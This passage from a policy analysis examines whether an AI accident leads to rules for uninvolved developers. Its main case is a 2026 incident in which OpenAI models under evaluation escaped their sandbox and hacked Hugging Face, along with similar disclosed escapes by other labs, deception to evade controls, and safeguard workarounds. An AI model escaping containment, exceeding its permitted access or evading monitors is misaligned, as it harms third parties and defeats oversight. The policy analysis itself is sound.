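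The changes were small relative to the dispute over them. The 2019 version left most of the 2016 rule as it was, according to the Federal Register (2026). The 2026 proposal would mainly reduce paperwork and give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, which officials expect to save about $434,000 over ten years. But Harvard's researchers also mention reports that the regulator had granted 1,700 waivers by 2019. Because waivers excuse particular companies from parts of a rule, a rule written for every company may apply less widely than its text suggests.

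### Robotaxis after the Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told reporters that Cruise had at first withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging, according to Smart Cities Dive.

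On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard. The order did not restrict any other company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

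Regulators probably limited their response to Cruise largely because only Cruise was accused of misleading them, in its case about the video. Any driverless car might drag a person its sensors had lost track of, and regulators could reasonably have asked every company whether its cars would do so. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, also used different driving software, so regulators could learn little about Waymo's cars from a fault in Cruise's.

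Waymo expanded while Cruise was off the road. On January 11, 2024, the department let it drive in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco peninsula, and on March 1 the state's utilities commission let it charge fares there. Fortune's *Waymo approved to expand robotaxi service in California* (2024) reported that Waymo called this a "vote of confidence in our operations".

Waymo had incidents too. Smart Cities Dive noted that Waymo cars had blocked a fire truck and stopped for a long time in dense fog, and that dozens of collisions in 2023 had involved Cruise or Waymo vehicles. In February 2024 a Waymo car hit a cyclist. Local officials tried to use the Cruise affair and these incidents to argue against the technology. Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) reported a push for SB 915, a state bill that would have required every robotaxi company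 to get permission from each city and county. The bill did not become law.

Los Angeles transport officials and San Francisco taxi workers both objected to Waymo's plans. The officials wanted the California Public Utilities Commission to wait for SB 915, and the taxi workers wanted new rules first. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), the staff replied that they could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. The objections concerned broader policy, which belonged in another procedure. A company that held a permit and met its terms thus had some protection against the reaction to another company's accident.

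California did adopt rules for every company, but two and a half years after the accident. Companies must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before deploying ordinary cars, provide a structured argument that the vehicles are safe, and answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can order all driverless cars out of an area. Police can now report a car's traffic violation to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

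The case for calling these regulations a delayed result of Cruise's accident is weak. The department's announcement does not mention Cruise, and the same regulations allowed driverless trucks in California, which the industry wanted. Companies also had time to influence the details. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, after which the department dropped, for example, a requirement that operators of heavy vehicles list every route. The growth of robotaxis might have brought similar rules even without the accident.

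The regulations also give the department power to limit one company's fleet by size, area, speed or weather. Because it can restrict a single company more precisely, the department may have even less reason to stop the others after the next accident.

### What decides the reach

Both orders and statutes can apply to one company or to many. Salazar stopped a whole industry with an order, because an existing statute let him suspend any drilling that threatened serious harm. California's officials could also choose whom to suspend, and they chose Cruise. Legislatures usually write statutes for categories of companies, though Congress named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in a 2024 law. The legal tool limits what officials can do, and within those limits their choice seems to depend mainly on whether they think the other companies have the same fault.

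Other industries fit this reasonably well. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 but not other airliners, because the suspect control system was specific to that model. In 1955 American health officials briefly suspended all polio vaccination after one manufacturer's vaccine caused polio, because they could not yet be sure the other manufacturers' vaccine was safe.

What happened to B after the hospital disaster would depend on what investigators found. If A had concealed bad test results, or had given its agent access that any sensible company would have refused, B would be in Waymo's position. If the failure came from a training method that all developers use, B would be in ExxonMobil's. Developers train their own models, but their methods are similar enough that a shared flaw would be quite plausible.

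Investigators might also fail to explain what went wrong inside the model, which would make it very hard for B to prove that its own agent was safe. Feldman thought it unreasonable to stop every company when "no one yet fully knows why" one rig had failed. After several hundred patients had died, a health minister might conclude instead that nobody should run such agents until the cause is known. Not knowing the cause can make a new law less likely, as in the dispute over COVID-19's origin, but it makes an emergency halt more likely to cover every company.

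Developers in the United States also need no federal licence to release a model, so A has no licence for federal officials to suspend. Officials could improvise, as they did in June 2026 when they used export controls against Anthropic's models. Otherwise they would have to ask Congress for a new law, which would probably apply to a category of companies. The lack of a licence requirement therefore makes a federal response less likely, but makes any response that does come more likely to include B.

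### Chatbots, teenagers and sexual images

AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure, but narrower harms have already led to rules for companies that were not responsible for them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. The next month the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

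Several of these companies had not been defendants in either case, so this is a form of regulatory spillover. It was mild, because the commission required answers but did not make anyone change a product. At least one of the companies that had not been defendants also had a reported problem of its own. Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

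California went further on October 13, 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243. The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

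SB 243 has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it covers even a three-person company with a companion app. SB 53, by contrast, places its heaviest duties on very large developers. A frontier developer whose models only write software for businesses would have no duties under SB 243, because the law excludes products of that kind. Legislators based the law's scope on what a product is for. If they did the same after the hospital disaster, they might regulate anyone who lets an AI agent control medical systems. Such a law would cover the software supplier, but it would cover company B only if B sold to hospitals.

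The timing also makes it hard to credit the law to any one case. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but months before the Raines', and Garcia campaigned for it. Newsom signed this bill, which applied to every company, and on the same day vetoed a stricter one that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

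Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Governments first acted only against X and xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British, Californian and European authorities opened investigations.

The laws that moved afterwards were aimed mostly at the images, and the main ones bind different people:

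- Britain brought into force an offence, which Parliament had passed in 2025, of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent. It binds the person who makes or asks for the image, whichever company's tool they use.
- British ministers also pressed on with a ban on tools designed to undress people in photographs. It would bind anyone who supplies such a tool, but they had announced it in December 2025, before the Grok affair reached its height.
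- The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. It would let victims sue the people who make or share such images, and a vote in the Senate does not make it law.
- European Union legislators took up a ban on AI systems that produce such images while they were amending the AI Act. This would apply to any company offering one in the EU.

A developer whose model already refused these requests would have little to change under any of the new rules. The rules formally applied to xAI's competitors, but the affair gave those companies hardly any reason to wish they had helped xAI with its safeguards.

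No statistics show how often an AI incident leads to rules for other companies. The closest study is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 of them. Depending on the database, 77 to 81 percent of the classified entries included at least one type of response missing from an earlier list, such as product restrictions, legal action, financial measures or denial. The study's main categories record the type of response but not whom it bound, so a lawsuit against one company and a law covering a hundred can fall into the same category. The study also used only one news article per entry, and an article written soon after an incident would miss a law passed two years later.

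### What "all developers" would have to mean

Suppose the hospital disaster leads one country to pass a law requiring anyone who trains a model there with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to have an outside laboratory test it before offering it to the public. Journalists would probably call this regulation of the AI industry.

A common estimate for the computation used in training is

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

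where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Company B trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the law applies. Company C trains one with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁵, and it does not. C's model might be somewhat less capable than B's, but C could still sell it to a hospital.

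| Company | What it does | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| B | Trains in the country with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and sells the model | Yes |
| C | Trains in the country with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations and sells the model | No, it is below the threshold |
| D | Trains abroad with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and sells to customers in the country online | No, the training happened elsewhere |
| E | Trained in the country with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published the model last year | No, the release came before the law |
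| F | Trains in the country with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and uses the model only for its own research | No, it never offers the model to the public |
| G | Downloads E's model and adapts it for hospitals with 10²³ operations | No, its own training is far below the threshold |

F has the most powerful model of all, and G is the company most like the supplier in the original disaster. Both escape.

Better drafting could close some of these gaps. The legislature could cover D by regulating sales instead of training, as the EU's AI Act does by covering any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Enforcement would still be difficult against a company with no office or assets in the country. Companies can also move their work abroad. Feldman expected the drilling halt to send rigs to other parts of the world, and it is easier for a customer to switch to a data centre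 abroad than for a company to move a rig.

E's case is harder because E published its *weights*, the file of parameters needed to run the model. The legislature could ban websites from distributing the file, but it could not recover the copies already on private computers, and E cannot correct them or switch them off. A rule on G, which uses the file, would do more good than a rule on E, but regulators would have to find every company like G, and there might be thousands.

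Lowering the threshold would bring in C, but also companies and universities whose models pose little danger. Even a well-chosen threshold would soon be out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, B could match its current model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law without becoming any safer. A threshold can also be too high from the start. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements only on systems more advanced than any that then existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but it also lets the European Commission designate smaller models, which is a sensible precaution against relying on one number.

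Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad duties, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and closely supervising how companies carry them out, then writing more specific rules as regulators learn. A broad duty would be harder for C or F to evade than a rule based on a number. But it would also give developers less certainty, cost more to enforce, and depend on expertise that Schuett and colleagues say regulators mostly lack.

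Models like F's are a problem for any law that applies only at release, because an AI system can escape or do damage while its developer is still testing it. SB 53 covers some risks from internal use, but it requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone has died or been hurt.

These exemptions do not defeat the argument about incentives, which requires only that B expect a rule to reach B. That expectation does not change if a university or a small foreign company is exempt, although B may resent competing with companies that do not have to pay for the tests. The exemptions matter more for the companies that hold them. D and F could cause the next disaster, and if they expect the law not to reach them, the threat of it gives them no reason to spend money on anyone's safety, including their own.

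## What governments did after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody died, and the event was far from catastrophic. But a developer had lost control of its AI, an uninvolved company had been harmed, and the public knew within days. The government response is therefore a partial test of premises 1 and 2.

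The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. OpenAI found no evidence of its models' escape until July 18 or 19. On July 21 it admitted that the models were responsible.

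Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. Meta had done so by August 6. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These disclosures made it much harder to blame the break-in on OpenAI's carelessness alone.

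People disagreed about what the event meant even after OpenAI admitted responsibility, which fits the pattern Birkland describes. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) collected reactions the day after the admission. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of incidents. A security researcher blamed a failure of control inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that guardrails on American models had hindered his company's defence, because they can block the analysis of an attack as if it were an attack. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model instead. One policy expert concluded that the United States should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones, while another expected governments to restrict open models.

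### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, before the break-in, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But OpenAI had no duty to report this one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The duty applies when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

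That exclusion applies to one category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer must report such behaviour even if nobody is hurt, but only if it substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The exclusion is sensible as long as the test stays contained, because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose to study it, and having to report every instance would overwhelm the state with reports and discourage testing. The legislature does not seem to have planned for a test that reaches another company.

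Lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies, since OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Covino and colleagues are therefore a little more cautious than KQED, and think the incident *likely* fell below the reporting thresholds of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. They add that these laws require little more than a summary in a report, and that no federal rule requires developers to report incidents involving models they use internally.

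Even if SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned nothing, because the report would have gone to the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but that the work was not finished. He had softened the bill after the governor vetoed its predecessor.

In the hospital disaster, company A would have to report that its agent had killed several hundred people, but by then everyone would know. Because of the gap, it would probably not have to report a test six months earlier in which the same agent escaped and hurt nobody. That report might have given regulators and company B some warning.

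California's legislators began a new session in December 2026 with a series of AI bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bills are still proposals. Some concern independent oversight of frontier developers, and others concern AI systems that improve themselves. A lawyer whom Newsweek interviewed named the Hugging Face break-in as one reason the public has lost trust in AI.

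### Actions against particular companies

In the United States, members of Congress sent letters and made inquiries about OpenAI's conduct, and Florida's attorney general took court action. A company can decline to answer a legislator's letter unless a committee backs it with a subpoena, but it risks punishment if it disobeys a court order. Even a successful case against OpenAI, however, would bind only OpenAI. Other developers might make some changes on their lawyers' advice, but they would have no new statute to obey.

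Covino and colleagues suggested that Congress also ask the whole industry how often each developer's internal models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year, and how many of those events the developer had disclosed to anyone. Such questions would cover company B. The answers could also determine whether B ends up in Waymo's position or ExxonMobil's, since they would show how unusual OpenAI's failure was.

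#### The European Commission

The European Union could act under an existing law, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

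By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On December 4, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission might find that neither company broke the law.

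Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. OpenAI might find the exemption harder to use than a company that had tested only unreleased models, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to the public on July 9, about the time of the escape. OpenAI was, however, still testing it with reduced safeguards.

The Commission is investigating two companies, but whether the Act covers internal testing matters to many more. If it does, every developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe will have to consider how it contains models before release. If the exemption applies, Europe has much the same gap as California, and legislators would have to close it. Regulation could therefore spread to other developers through the interpretation of an existing law, without a new one being passed.

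The EU's response is the clearest case in 2026 of a government with binding powers using them after the incidents. It gives only limited support to premise 1, because the EU adopted the law two years before the break-in. It gives stronger support to Peters and Hogwood's point about existing programmes. European officials already had a statute and powers to enforce it, so they could start asking questions while Congress was still arguing about whether anyone should have the power to ask them.

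#### Britain and China

Neither Britain nor China seems to have made public any binding rule in response to the break-in by early December. This is only weak evidence that they made none, particularly for China, where officials can instruct companies without announcing it. OpenAI and Hugging Face are also both based elsewhere, so an incident with British or Chinese victims would make it easier to judge the two governments.

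### Bills for the whole industry

Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Both would apply to developers that had nothing to do with the break-in.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for the bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also links the bill to the break-in.

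The switch, the bill's best-known measure, probably wouldn't have prevented this incident. OpenAI discovered the escape several days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and a company can't shut down a system that it doesn't know is misbehaving. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve records would probably have helped more. The switch may still be a good idea, because it is better suited to the kind of disaster that the incident made people fear. In the hospital disaster, for example, everyone would know which agent to stop.

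The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, was sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits by outside experts, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). From its date of introduction alone, a reader might conclude that the break-in prompted this bill too.

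The drafting history suggests that the break-in did not prompt the FRONTIER Act. The bill's sponsors had released a draft of the wider package on June 4, five weeks before the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts that draft at 269 pages and describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. The version in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) carries a time stamp from the morning of July 22, the day after OpenAI's admission, which is too soon for the sponsors to have written the bill in response. At most, the break-in affected when they introduced it and how many people noticed.

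#### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

July's FRONTIER Act bill defined a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The imaginary statute that F escaped had the same threshold but covered only companies that offered their models to the public. Under the bill, F becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that large, even if it never sells anything. That is the right approach for a break-in that happened during internal testing.

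The definition adds the operations used in any later substantial modification to those used in the original training run. G's adapted version of E's model would therefore count as a frontier model, although G itself performed only 10²³ operations. It is less clear whether G would count as having trained it. C would remain outside the definition, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

For company B, the bill might have meant fewer new rules in total. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to FAI, a think tank that supported it. The June draft went further in overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this part made it harmful on balance. A federal law that follows an incident can thus limit regulation as well as add to it,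 and a developer might reasonably prefer one federal audit to the rules several states would otherwise have written.

#### September in the Senate

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate activity increased that month, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Negotiators were also drafting a bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

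On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States, and the company would control the switch. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software for prescribing drugs, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

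On September 29, Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Headlines that the Senate "blocked" these bills are accurate but easy to misread, because one objection is no evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted. It does suggest that neither sponsor could get time for an ordinary vote before the election. Cruz wanted his own bill and was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by the end of September. Paul's proposal to study the danger first is probably the more typical obstacle.

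#### The stronger bills of December

The next group of bills went much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

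The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of them. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

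None of the proposals below had any legal force in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and the government can order it | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audits, incident reports and risk plans, with duties that depend on size | Introduced in the House on July 23; Trahan has since revised it |
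| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch that the company controls | Stopped by Paul's objection on September 16 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | An AI Safety Board | Stopped by Cruz's objection on September 29 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Has no Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding standards | Discussion draft, released on December 2 |
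| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Announced in the Senate on December 3 |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply to company B until the summer of 2028.

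A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which makes hearings and votes more likely. But any bill might still not become law, because President Trump has opposed new AI rules and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

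The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino. A company should:

1. monitor what its frontier models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment;
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all of this.

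The first layer includes making sure models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The wording may be the most direct effect the incidents have had on any US government document. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says legislators might eventually turn the measures into law. In early December the administration's task force set December 31 as the deadline for hiring outside auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) added that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date, and that minimum standards for their internal controls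 were due by January 31, 2027. Until auditors have done some work, nobody outside the companies can tell how much difference the commitments have made.

A deadline makes a voluntary promise easier to check, but the promise still isn't legally binding. An auditor hired by the company may also have a reason to be lenient, unless someone else decides who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit must cover. The administration can put pressure on a company that ignores its promises, as it showed Anthropic in June.

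The accord covers more companies than were involved in the incidents. Google, xAI and Nvidia all signed, although Mascellino does not link the accord to disclosures by Google or xAI, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Microsoft did not sign, nor did any foreign developer. If company B had signed, it would have accepted new work after a rival's failure, as expected under premise 2. But premise 2 concerns binding law, and B could have refused to sign.

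### What else was happening

Frontier AI was already a major political subject before July 16. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to that announcement.

President Trump's order of early June invited developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release, and stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence. It also told agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cybersecurity capabilities. Kahn and Forlini report that the administration soon became more assertive. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, the government imposed the June 12 export controls on Fable and Mythos.

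Those controls formally applied to foreign users, but Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the restrictions two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for how serious such workarounds are. Around the same time, OpenAI said officials had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. It released the model widely on July 9, after talks about safeguards.

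The order of events counts against a simple version of premise 1. The government took its most forceful known action against a frontier developer, Anthropic, before the break-in, over a weakness that a business partner had found. Its broadest agreement with the industry came after the break-in and was voluntary. The difference may have less to do with the amount of harm than with the fact that, in the earlier case, officials could stretch a law to fit and Anthropic could fix the weakness in a fortnight.

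The June controls also became a reason for legislation. In their announcement, Lieu and Moran complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and present the Kill Switch Act as the remedy for both that problem and the break-in. The self-regulation in the accord also had a precedent. According to Kahn and Forlini, Bloomberg reported the week before OpenAI's admission that the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry standards body modelled on the one American brokerage firms use.

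Later events also gave lawmakers reasons to act. In late July, employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to that statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and several company leaders called for regulation. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) mentions both the warnings and developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". Adam Schiff later sponsored the MONITOR Act, and even he would find it hard to say how much each contributed.

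The midterm elections of November 3 may have slowed the Senate in September but improved the prospects of the December bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance of legislation before the vote was essentially gone, and Kennedy doubted that a bill could pass in the weeks after it either. Warner expected Congress to be away until the election was over. The election then gave control to the party whose members had sponsored most of the stronger bills.

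Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own but was one of several events that had alarmed American policymakers. That is probably the best description of its effect. Sponsors took an example and some of their wording from the incidents, but most of the proposals drew on earlier plans or also addressed other concerns. This history fits well with Birkland's view that events speed up existing trends.

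### How far a catastrophe would be different

By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, the United States had no new federal statute on frontier developers. This is weak evidence against premise 1, because there was little reason to expect a statute so soon after an incident without casualties.

A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose that someone began 80 percent confident that Congress would pass a binding law after a true catastrophe. They think that a Congress of this kind would still have had a 90 percent chance of passing nothing in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. A Congress that would ignore even a catastrophe would have had a 98 percent chance. Their confidence after seeing no law should be

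**(0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 0.79**

so it falls only from 80 percent to 79. The inputs are invented, but the answer will be similar for anyone who thought that inaction was likely in either case. A binding law would have been much stronger evidence the other way.

The break-in was in one respect an easier test than the hospital disaster, because OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure. Legislators did not have to wait for investigators to identify the developer. Company A would face claims from hundreds of families, so its lawyers might well advise it to admit nothing.

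In most other respects, the break-in was less likely to lead to new rules than a disaster that killed hundreds of patients would be. Neither company asked for more regulation afterwards, and Hugging Face, the victim, wanted models with fewer restrictions. The families of dead patients would be far more sympathetic witnesses, and some of them would probably campaign for a law, as Megan Garcia did over chatbots. Hundreds of deaths would also make it harder for a senator to object alone and call for further study. Because nobody was hurt in the break-in, it can't show how large these effects would be.

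The episode is more informative about premise 2. When legislators began writing rules, they wrote them for categories of developers, not for OpenAI. The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta made that choice easy to defend. Covino and colleagues had already argued that an incident like this "could have involved any frontier AI company". Officials likewise stopped the whole deepwater drilling industry in 2010 because they believed other companies shared the fault. A case more like Cruise's might lead to narrower proposals.

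But a bill's coverage can shrink before it becomes law. Legislators may raise a threshold or exempt an industry to win votes, and companies lobby hardest over the details when a bill is likely to pass. The December bills are therefore better evidence of whom their sponsors want to regulate than of whom a final law would cover.

Events after July are also some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that each new incident will seem like old news. Jacobs was still citing the break-outs in November, and the proposals had become stronger since the summer. But the September warnings may explain this better than the incidents do, and politicians who keep mentioning a danger may still never vote on it.

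Whatever happens to the current bills, legislators now have draft rules for licensing models, placing evaluators inside companies and shutting systems down. If the hospital disaster happened in 2027, they could choose among these drafts within days. Some of the rules would already have applied to company B if Congress had passed them earlier.

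## Whether careful companies pay for a rival's accident

Even if legislators respond to the hospital disaster with a law that covers every developer, company B could end up richer. Economists distinguish two effects of an accident on the failed company's rivals. *Contagion* is what rivals lose when distrust and new rules spread to them. The *competition effect* is what they gain when the failed company's customers switch to them, as Waymo may have gained after Cruise's accident. Both can happen at once, since one hospital group might replace A's agent with B's while another stops using AI agents altogether. Premise 3 holds only if B loses more through distrust and new rules than it gains from A's customers.

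### How an event study works

Lost customers and new rules cost a company money over several years, but investors start guessing at the total within hours. Researchers therefore often look at share prices, using a method called an *event study*. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the stock market. Then they calculate the return that the shares should have had around the date of the accident, and subtract it from the actual return:

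**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their usual return when the market does not move. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for each day or week.

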